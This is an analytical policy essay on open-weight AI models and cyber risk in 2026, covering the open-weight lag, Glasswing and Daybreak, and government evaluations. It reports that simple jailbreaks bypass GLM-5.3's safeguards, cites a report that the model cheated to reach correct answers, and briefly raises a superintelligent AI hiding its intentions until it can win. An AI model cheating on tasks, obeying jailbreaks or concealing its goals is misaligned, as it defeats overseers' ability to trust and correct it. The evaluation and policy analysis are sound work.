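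Providers can also deal with refusals by approving defenders for security work. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for this purpose. If every provider had such a programme and Hugging Face had joined in advance, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. The incident therefore supports giving defenders a capable model that won't refuse them, and open weights are one way to do that. With open weights, defenders don't need a provider's approval in the middle of a crisis. Hugging Face itself advises defenders to have a model ready to run on their own infrastructure, but says that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

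### Lambert's claim that an open-weight Mythos would have been "fine"

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is a prominent supporter of open-weight models. His position through 2026 is useful to follow because he made a testable claim and then revisited it in public.

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, people warned about what would happen when an open-weight model caught up. Lambert responded in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* by pointing out that similar alarms about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had passed. He guessed that a model the size of Mythos would need about 100 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, so far fewer people could run it than download it. He also thought it unhealthy for the world to depend on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure.

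But Lambert accepted that cyber abuse might be a red line beyond which releasing an open-weight model becomes "morally grey", and he called the delay of 6 to 18 months before open models match closed ones "a total blessing". Cost has also become less of a barrier since then. Hyperstack's July price for a cluster that can run Kimi K3 comes to about $1,500 a day, although Kimi K3 is smaller than the model Lambert had in mind.

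On 6 October, Lambert went further, arguing that if Mythos had been released as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". The weights of GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos at hacking, had by then been public for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought an open release of Mythos would have led to more incidents, but he expected existing trends to accelerate without a sudden jump in risk. He wrote that people who predicted open-weight models would cripple digital infrastructure had made a falsifiable prediction and were "set up to be wrong".

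A quiet September is weak evidence of what would have happened if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. GLM-5.3 arrived months after Mythos, and defenders had used that time to find flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report from Anthropic, say that the trusted defenders to whom the company gave Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In April, the software still contained most of those flaws. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for investigators to work out which model they used.

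Later in October, companies disclosed a rush of critical vulnerabilities, and reports of successful hacks increased. In a podcast on 25 October, Lambert (2026), *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand said they wanted to discuss whether they had been wrong, among other questions. Five days later, Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, gave a fuller answer.

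Some critics had told Lambert that the people worried about AI had never predicted the disaster he said they had. He answered by quoting the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, and Anthropic, which had said that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert thought the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had been more reasonable in predicting chaos. The quotations prove less than Lambert suggests. Wiblin did predict disaster, but Anthropic said only what could happen, and a few quiet weeks can't refute that.

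Lambert wrote that he largely stood by the October claim but was nervous about it, and that he was not a cybersecurity expert. He withdrew the word "fine", or at least his confidence in it. He now expected that the industry would be forced to change how it works with software, which would be expensive and take hard work. He also gave more credit to people who had described a new era of instability. He said the chaos had so far mostly affected companies that run large digital products, and he distinguished this from public infrastructure going down.

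Lambert still had a reason to doubt the worst predictions. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. He pointed out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, so finding the exploit was only one step.

Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the same weeks differently in *AI #192*. He wrote, the day before Lambert's post, that well-intentioned security testers had carried out most of the important hacks so far, so the lack of major damage was "borrowed time". Both interpretations fit what had happened by then. Lambert's revised view is more accurate than his first but harder to test, because he says that the word "fine" suits people who already expected difficulty and understates the problem for everyone else. A prediction about something countable, such as how many hospitals lose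 their systems for more than a day, would be more useful to both sides.

### The marginal-risk test

Lambert's question was really about comparison, because he was asking how much worse an open-weight Mythos would have made things. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had proposed a general way to answer such questions in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Their test of marginal risk has six steps:

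1. Say exactly what the threat is, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviewed research on misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that the existing studies were not enough to establish how much risk open models added. That finding was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it can't be carried over to models that build exploits on their own.

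The answer in 2026 depends heavily on the second step. R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, a model already on public sale. On CyberGym, a test of whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities, Opus scored 66.6% and Mythos 83.1%. If an attack needed five steps and each model succeeded at each step as often as it did on this test, Opus would complete the attack 13% of the time and Mythos 40%. Real attacks don't work exactly like this, but a 16.5-point gap on a test can mean a much larger gap in practice.

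Opus is also a closed model, and an attacker has to get past its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3's main benefit to an attacker may therefore be that it is a strong model that will carry out harmful requests. Anthropic, which published the report, competes with Z.AI and has an interest in this conclusion. The report does acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, but concludes that the model significantly increases what malicious actors can do.

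The comparison also changes with every release. GLM-5.3 added a good deal to what attackers could do with earlier open-weight models. The next model with the same abilities will add almost nothing, because attackers will already have GLM-5.3. The test is therefore most informative about the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability, and developers can use it to excuse every later model at that level.

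Supporters of open models should accept the same test for benefits, comparing the open model with what defenders would have used otherwise. Hugging Face would have relied on slower work by people, or on a closed model if a provider had approved its use in time. The open model helped, but by less than the difference between having AI and having none.

### What happens as both sides invest more

If cheap models let attackers and defenders alike search for far more vulnerabilities, it isn't obvious who gains. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, models software attacks in which both sides look for flaws in the same program and the attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed. In the model, extra effort by both sides favours the attacker when both invest little, but the defender when both already invest a lot. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this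 offensive-then-defensive scaling, and found the same pattern in a simple model of ground invasions.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each search has a 1% chance of finding any particular one. After k searches, a side has found a given flaw with probability q = 1−0.99^k. The attacker can use that flaw if the attacker has found it and the defender hasn't, which has probability q(1−q). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is therefore

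1−(1−q(1−q))^10.

| Searches by each side | Chance that a side has found a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 70 | 51% | 94% |
| 300 | 95% | 38% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.04% |

At first, more searching by both sides mostly helps the attacker, because the defender is unlikely to have found the same flaws. The attacker does best when each side has found about half of the flaws. After that, the defender has fixed most of what the attacker finds, and with enough searching the attacker has almost nothing left to use.

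This is perhaps the best theoretical reason to expect defenders to win in the end, and it allows for a bad period first. Lambert's post of 30 October similarly describes an exponential rise in vulnerabilities that would take a long time to level off. But nobody knows which row of the table describes today's software, and the answer probably differs between a browser that thousands of experts have examined and the program that runs a factory's pumps.

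The example also assumes that the two sides search equally hard. If attackers make 500 searches and defenders only 50, the attackers are almost certain to have a usable flaw. The example assumes a fixed number of flaws too, but developers keep writing new software, and Hugging Face warns of more vulnerabilities, produced more quickly, in closed code that only one organisation can fix. If new flaws appear as fast as defenders remove old ones, the program never reaches the bottom row of the table.

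The example treats the two searches as independent, which probably makes defenders' prospects look worse than they are, because two people who run the same model on the same program will tend to find the same flaws. If they found exactly the same ones, the attacker would never have a flaw that the defender had missed. This is an argument for letting defenders have the models that attackers use, although it helps only defenders who run them.

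### Equal access and unequal speed

A flaw stays dangerous until users install a fix, so the most important assumption, that the danger ends as soon as the defender finds the flaw, does not hold in practice. If both sides get the same model at the same time, an attacker may be able to use it within hours, while a hospital has to wait for its supplier to provide a fix and then find a time to restart its machines. This delay, known as the patch gap, could leave many organisations exposed even at the bottom of the table.

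The worst-protected organisations may be slow to improve their defences. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, they have spent little on security because they assumed that nobody would bother to attack them, and many are likely to invest more only after suffering substantial damage. The gap between large and small companies in their ability to withstand attacks may also be widening, according to *Geopolitics and the cyber resilience gap belong in your threat model* (Zorz, 2026), an interview with Akshay Joshi of the World Economic Forum. Even Hugging Face, which used AI to match its attacker's speed during the investigation, afterwards changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

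Supporters of wide access have a good reply for some of these cases. Developers can run a model on new code before publishing it, so that flaws it finds never reach users and nobody has to install a fix. A company that runs its software on its own servers can repair it once for all its customers, including those with no security staff. Saxe expects AI agents eventually to make repairs as well as find problems, though he says this will take an enormous amount of innovation. Small organisations could then benefit from models they never run themselves.

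This works much less well for old equipment, for software whose maker has gone out of business, and for systems that can't be restarted without stopping a hospital ward or a production line. Williamson argues that restrictions would at best delay determined attackers and could leave defenders worse off. But a six-month delay could help a great deal if an organisation needs six months to replace a vulnerable system, provided it learns about the problem at the start and uses the time.

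## The argument for preparing before dangerous abilities spread

People who take a middle position accept that nobody can stop dangerous abilities from spreading for long, but point out that these abilities have so far appeared first in closed models. Until open-weight models catch up, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, and some can use the better model themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran large programmes on this principle in 2026. Their results suggest that finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them.

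### Adaptation buffers

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was replying to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. Toner thinks this confuses two kinds of target. A government can hope to control the most capable model in existence, because building it takes an enormous computing cluster. But guiding a novice through an attack on a power grid takes a fixed level of capability, which quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce once somebody has reached it.

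Toner imagines nuclear weapons needing less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land. Real nuclear controls have been enormously costly, as the Knight First Amendment Institute points out, and governments could partly enforce them only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

Toner would therefore use the interval to make society harder to hurt. Governments could help infrastructure operators rework their security and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. In biology, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and pay for vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these measures only as a sketch. Many of them don't require AI. Toner also favours lengthening the interval, either by delaying open releases for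 a while or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had set out the broader idea a year before in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an ability that has spread to a given extent, without changing the ability or who has it. Their example is a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails and steal a company's secrets. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding its staff's contact details, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can train staff to spot such emails and limit who may open sensitive files, which is defence. It can also keep false documents among the real ones so that a successful theft is worth less, which is remedy. Remedies are particularly useful here because they still help if attackers get the ability sooner than expected.

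### The hardening-time condition

Preparation protects a system in time only if hardening it takes less time than the open-weight lag. Hardening a piece of software includes finding the flaw, writing a fix, testing it and installing it on every machine that needs it. A defender who starts late has less time, so the exact condition is

H < L − s,

where H is the hardening time, L is the lag, and s is how long after the closed model reached the ability the defender started work. With a lag of six months, a hospital that starts two months late has four months left. If a good forecast lets it start three months before the closed model exists, s is −3 and it has nine.

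A browser that updates itself can meet this condition. Mozilla tried an early version of Mythos Preview on its Firefox browser. Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes a statement that Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in that trial. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all that April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. SecurityWeek notes that such counts can include bugs that no attacker could have used.

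Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to match Mythos at hacking, which would make the lag about five months. If nearly all Firefox users had the new version within two months, they would have been safe from those 271 flaws three months before an open-weight model matched Mythos. But the condition covers only the flaws that defenders have found, and Epoch AI still managed to build its file-stealing website for Firefox with GLM-5.3.

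Equipment that its owner replaces once a decade fails the condition badly. An invented water company, for example, might have 1,000 pump controllers whose maker no longer issues fixes. If the company replaces 100 a year, a six-month lag gives it time to replace 50, and the other 950 are still running when the open-weight model arrives. Doubling the lag would let it replace only another 50. A programmer who blogs as jyn made the same point about real infrastructure in September, warning that "the hard part is deployment, not fixing the bugs themselves". Critical systems often need an in-person visit, or an update staged carefully to avoid an outage.

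The water company may have a faster option, such as disconnecting the controllers from the internet. H is the time that the quickest adequate measure takes, so disconnecting them could turn a failure into a pass in a few weeks. The company would then have to send people to the pumps for jobs it used to do remotely.

Toner accepts that the strategy can fail. The buffer may be too short, or the changes too hard to make, and very fast progress could bring several new threats at once. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would be no lag for that ability, and so no time to prepare.

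### Who got access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The model's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it.

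By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, the figure Fasano and colleagues later cited. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among those given access.

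### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The figure of 10,000 is the number of discoveries. Nobody outside the project can tell how many of them the partners have fixed in their own software, because the partners don't have to publish this. Anthropic does publish figures for the open-source code that it scans itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces most of the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

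| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting for one tripled. Maintainers released about 100 patches a month over this period. At that rate, the flaws waiting in November would take nearly four years to clear. That estimate is probably too high, since many of the reports were recent and maintainers won't fix some of the bugs. However, the table counts a flaw as patched once a fix exists, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed it.

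The top row counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected flaws before anyone has checked them. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, one sixth of the total, and confirmed 94% of those. They counted a bug as confirmed even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer didn't intend to fix it.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has followed the project since April and thinks it has fallen far short of its publicity. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 fixes. *Glasswing* (2026), by the German technology site KIberblick, attributes the gap between 217 and 629 to different definitions. The lower figure counts flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the higher one includes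 every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. On either count, at least seven in eight reported flaws were still open.

The other criticisms in Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, are harder to answer. Garrity found in September that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Anthropic's headline numbers for serious flaws may therefore be too high wherever they rely on Claude's own ratings.

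Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attacks would also be rare if defenders had found and fixed these flaws first. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how often attackers exploit comparable flaws that nobody reported early.

Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching are now the bottleneck. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and by May several had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Anthropic's Claude Security tool scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. In the first three weeks after its release, users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with a model anyone could buy. H may therefore depend as much on who owns the code as on how good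 the model is.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's rival programme, Daybreak, concentrates on repairs. When OpenAI expanded it on 22 June 2026, approved defenders could use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) names about thirty security and consulting firms that could build that version into their products. A smaller group whose work needed it could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is more capable and more permissive. OpenAI had also made access agreements with ENISA and six countries, including Australia, Germany and Japan.

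Daybreak's figures are much larger than Glasswing's, but the two aren't comparable. Anthropic's 629 covers other people's open-source projects, whereas customers of Codex Security, Daybreak's scanning tool, mostly repair code they control. Codex Security had examined more than 30,000 codebases since March. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the software had automatically judged over 500,000 to be fixed. The reviewers' count is the better guide, because the other depends on a program's judgement of whether a flaw has gone. OpenAI doesn't give the total number of findings, so the repair rate can't be calculated.

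A smaller part of Daybreak, Patch the Planet, deals with the bottleneck in open-source work. OpenAI founded it with the security company Trail of Bits, and it pays experts to check reports, remove duplicates and help maintainers with fixes. Its first five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of completed patches. That is a modest number next to 4,458, but experts who deliver fixes reduce maintainers' work instead of adding to it, as unchecked reports do.

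### Does early access mainly help large firms?

When a company chooses who gets a model first, it also chooses who can improve their security first. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and several sell security products. Lawmakers and others worried that limits on sharing what the partners found would leave smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had changed its policy amid this pressure. Representative Josh Gottheimer had written to the company that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks.

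Small organisations benefit when the makers of their software fix it, even if they never use the model. Anthropic says that many of the June members maintain code that other organisations rely on, and estimates that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people.

This doesn't help with a program that one hospital commissioned for itself, or with a badly configured network. For those, small organisations need the tools themselves, and the two companies gradually made them available. On 10 August, OpenAI widened its partner programme (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). On 21 August, Anthropic let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and promised $35 million in credits for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). These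 customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model other instructions, which makes misuse harder.

But GLM-5.3's weights were public by early September. A business that first got Mythos-level scanning on 21 August had at best about two weeks before anyone could download a comparable model. In the terms of the condition, s was nearly as long as L. The business could have started scanning earlier with a weaker model and found many of the same flaws. Still, at most a few hundred organisations got the full buffer.

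### Warnings that nobody acts on

Early warning helps only if someone acts on it. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with them that it was too late to keep such abilities from criminals, and wanted governments to concentrate on tightening security, which Uren expected to be "a heavy lift".

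History gives some reason for pessimism. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. They blame such delays on poor communication, institutions that lack the money or skill to respond, and the difficulty of coordinating between countries. Even people who take warnings seriously may receive more than they can handle. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program built into a great many other products, announced that from 26 October they would accept reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, citing an "avalanche" of reports.

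One answer is to rely less on people choosing to act. Automatic updates and hosted services leave the repair to the supplier. Where neither is possible, jyn wants laws that set deadlines for fixing known flaws, with public money for hospitals and local governments. Better reports also help. KIberblick uses AI to search for flaws on a small scale and checks each one before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Nobody knows whether this would work for 38,000 candidates, because checking takes skilled people, whom the larger projects lack.

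### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander shares this pessimism about warnings but draws a different lesson. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he argues that the public "hates preparing for impending threats, but loves reacting" once they arrive, citing COVID-19 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. He concludes that campaigners should spend their political capital on early action only where the first disaster would come too late to learn from.

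Alexander thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI would be such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it could win. Criminals with open-weight models would instead hack some companies and cause billions of dollars in damage, and governments would then ban the models long before the internet collapsed. Biological attacks are more frightening, but most past ones killed nobody, and Alexander expects AI to make them twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. A first attack with two victims would make governments panic. A campaign for an early ban would lose to a strong and sincere coalition and use up goodwill that other causes need. Alexander also thinks open weights have real benefits and that their supporters may turn out to be right.

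The strongest objection Alexander raises to his own argument is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the time AI makes attackers twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first disaster would then be a huge one. Going from twofold to a thousandfold takes about nine doublings. Suppose would-be attackers make one attempt a year on average, at random times. If effectiveness doubles every six months, this takes four and a half years, and the chance of no attempt in that time is about 1%. If it doubles every month, this takes nine months, and the chance is 47%.

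Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone will get people's attention. The first reply may be right, and at six attempts a year the 47% would fall to about 1%. The second is weaker because, as Alexander notes, hundreds of people get hacked every day, so people may react to a gradual rise in hacking more as they do to smoking than as they did to 11 September. A government alarmed by hacking would also spend its money on computer security, which does nothing to screen DNA orders.

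A ban after the first disaster can stop the next release, but the attackers will still have the model they used, and defenders will have to harden every system it can attack. Waiting therefore works only if defenders can finish that hardening between the first small disaster and the first large one. They could probably do so for a browser, but they could not for the water company's pumps. The company can start isolating the pumps now, without waiting for agreement on open weights.

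## How quickly dangerous abilities reach downloadable models

The time defenders have to prepare depends on the open-weight lag, which several groups measured in 2026. Most tested an open-weight model, found a closed model that did about equally well, and counted the months between the two releases. For hacking, most estimates fall between four and seven months.

This method gives the shortest warning that defenders had. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and on some tests matched a closed model from February, a lag of four months. The lag was longer for any abilities that closed models had reached before February and open-weight models lacked until GLM-5.2. Nearly all the measurements concern hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results.

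### AISI's tests in July 2026

AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest eight needed more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

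AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack without help. In the test, "The Last Ones", an attacker has to complete 32 steps to get through a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The results can't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

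AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months comes from these two sets of tests. It slightly understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than seven months.

In unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag seems to have shortened, but the 2026 figure is based on only two models. AISI also noted that closed models made some of their largest jumps in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

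The simulated network had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, an intruder who sets off many alarms may lose access before step 11. The results are therefore better evidence of which model is more capable than of how often either would succeed against a well-defended target.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, enough to pay for 71 attempts with V4-Pro. If V4-Pro had a 1% chance of completing the attack each time, 71 independent attempts would give it a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. But if it always stalls at a step it lacks the skill for, extra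 attempts won't help.

### CAISI's tests and Kimi K3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, got a similar result for GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The model's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2.

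CAISI combines the results of many tests into one scale, using a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. A model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one should solve it about 91% of the time.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets each flaw and its fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%, although Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only two months before GLM-5.2 came out.

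Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it jointly. On average it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody gave it initial access.

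Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76% for the top US models. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

### Five views of GLM-5.3

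Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's closed model Fable 5. This is also slightly above the 83.1% that R Street reported for Mythos Preview, although scores from different testers aren't strictly comparable.

The two models also performed similarly in Anthropic's own tests in September. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters story, says that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, which matches the reported counts of 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by six or more successes about half the time, so this result alone can't show that Mythos was better.

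CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US models. Epoch AI estimated a longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

These estimates conflict more than they seem to. A four-month lag would put GLM-5.3, when it was announced, level with the best closed models of mid-April, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whereas a lag of six to seven months would put it level with those of January or February, which were much weaker at hacking. GLM-5.3 can't have been at both levels overall, but it could have been near Mythos Preview at building exploits and further behind at other things.

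The security company Irregular found some evidence of this. It gave GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios that required multi-stage attacks across simulated networks, and the model completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with slightly different tests. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. AISI had found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, which was further behind on the long attack than on short tasks.

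Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* tested a different skill, finding flaws in code. The newer GLM-5.3 found 14% of them, no better than GLM-5.2's 16%. GLM-5.3 matched Claude Opus 4.8 at $0.15 per real flaw found, compared with $1.04 for Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 scored well below the older Opus 4.7 on the same test, so Opus 4.8 is a poor basis for ranking models by date.

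### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Claude Mythos 5 is a closed model from June, so the lag was about four months to Kimi's launch and five to the release of its weights. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the abilities available to anyone had risen.

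The new networks are harder than The Last Ones. One of them, Doing Life, imitates a small company that has followed basic security guidance. It has antivirus software on every machine and no longer accepts weaker login methods (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro completed Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model finished the hardest network, Zero Energy.

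Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. A model with a true success rate of 50% would still succeed at most twice in ten attempts about 5% of the time. The match is more convincing because it held on all three networks, but a moderate difference in either direction is still possible.

AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, but Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot offers it to customers and refused nothing. Faisal puts Kimi's cost at about $42 per successful run. If that figure excludes failed runs, and they cost the same, an attacker with a 30% success rate would spend about $140 per success.

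This result is surprising because Moonshot had tried to make the model worse at hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Maier (2026) describes the aim more narrowly in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, as reducing the model's ability to write working exploits. Moonshot may still have achieved that narrower aim, since breaking into a company network also depends on planning, stolen passwords and badly configured machines.

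### Why the estimates differ

| Open-weight model | Tester | What the tester measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI | Hacking | 6–10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Long simulated attack | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking, several tests combined | 4 |
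| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, as reported by AsiaOne | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking index | 6–7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Long simulated attacks | 4–5 |

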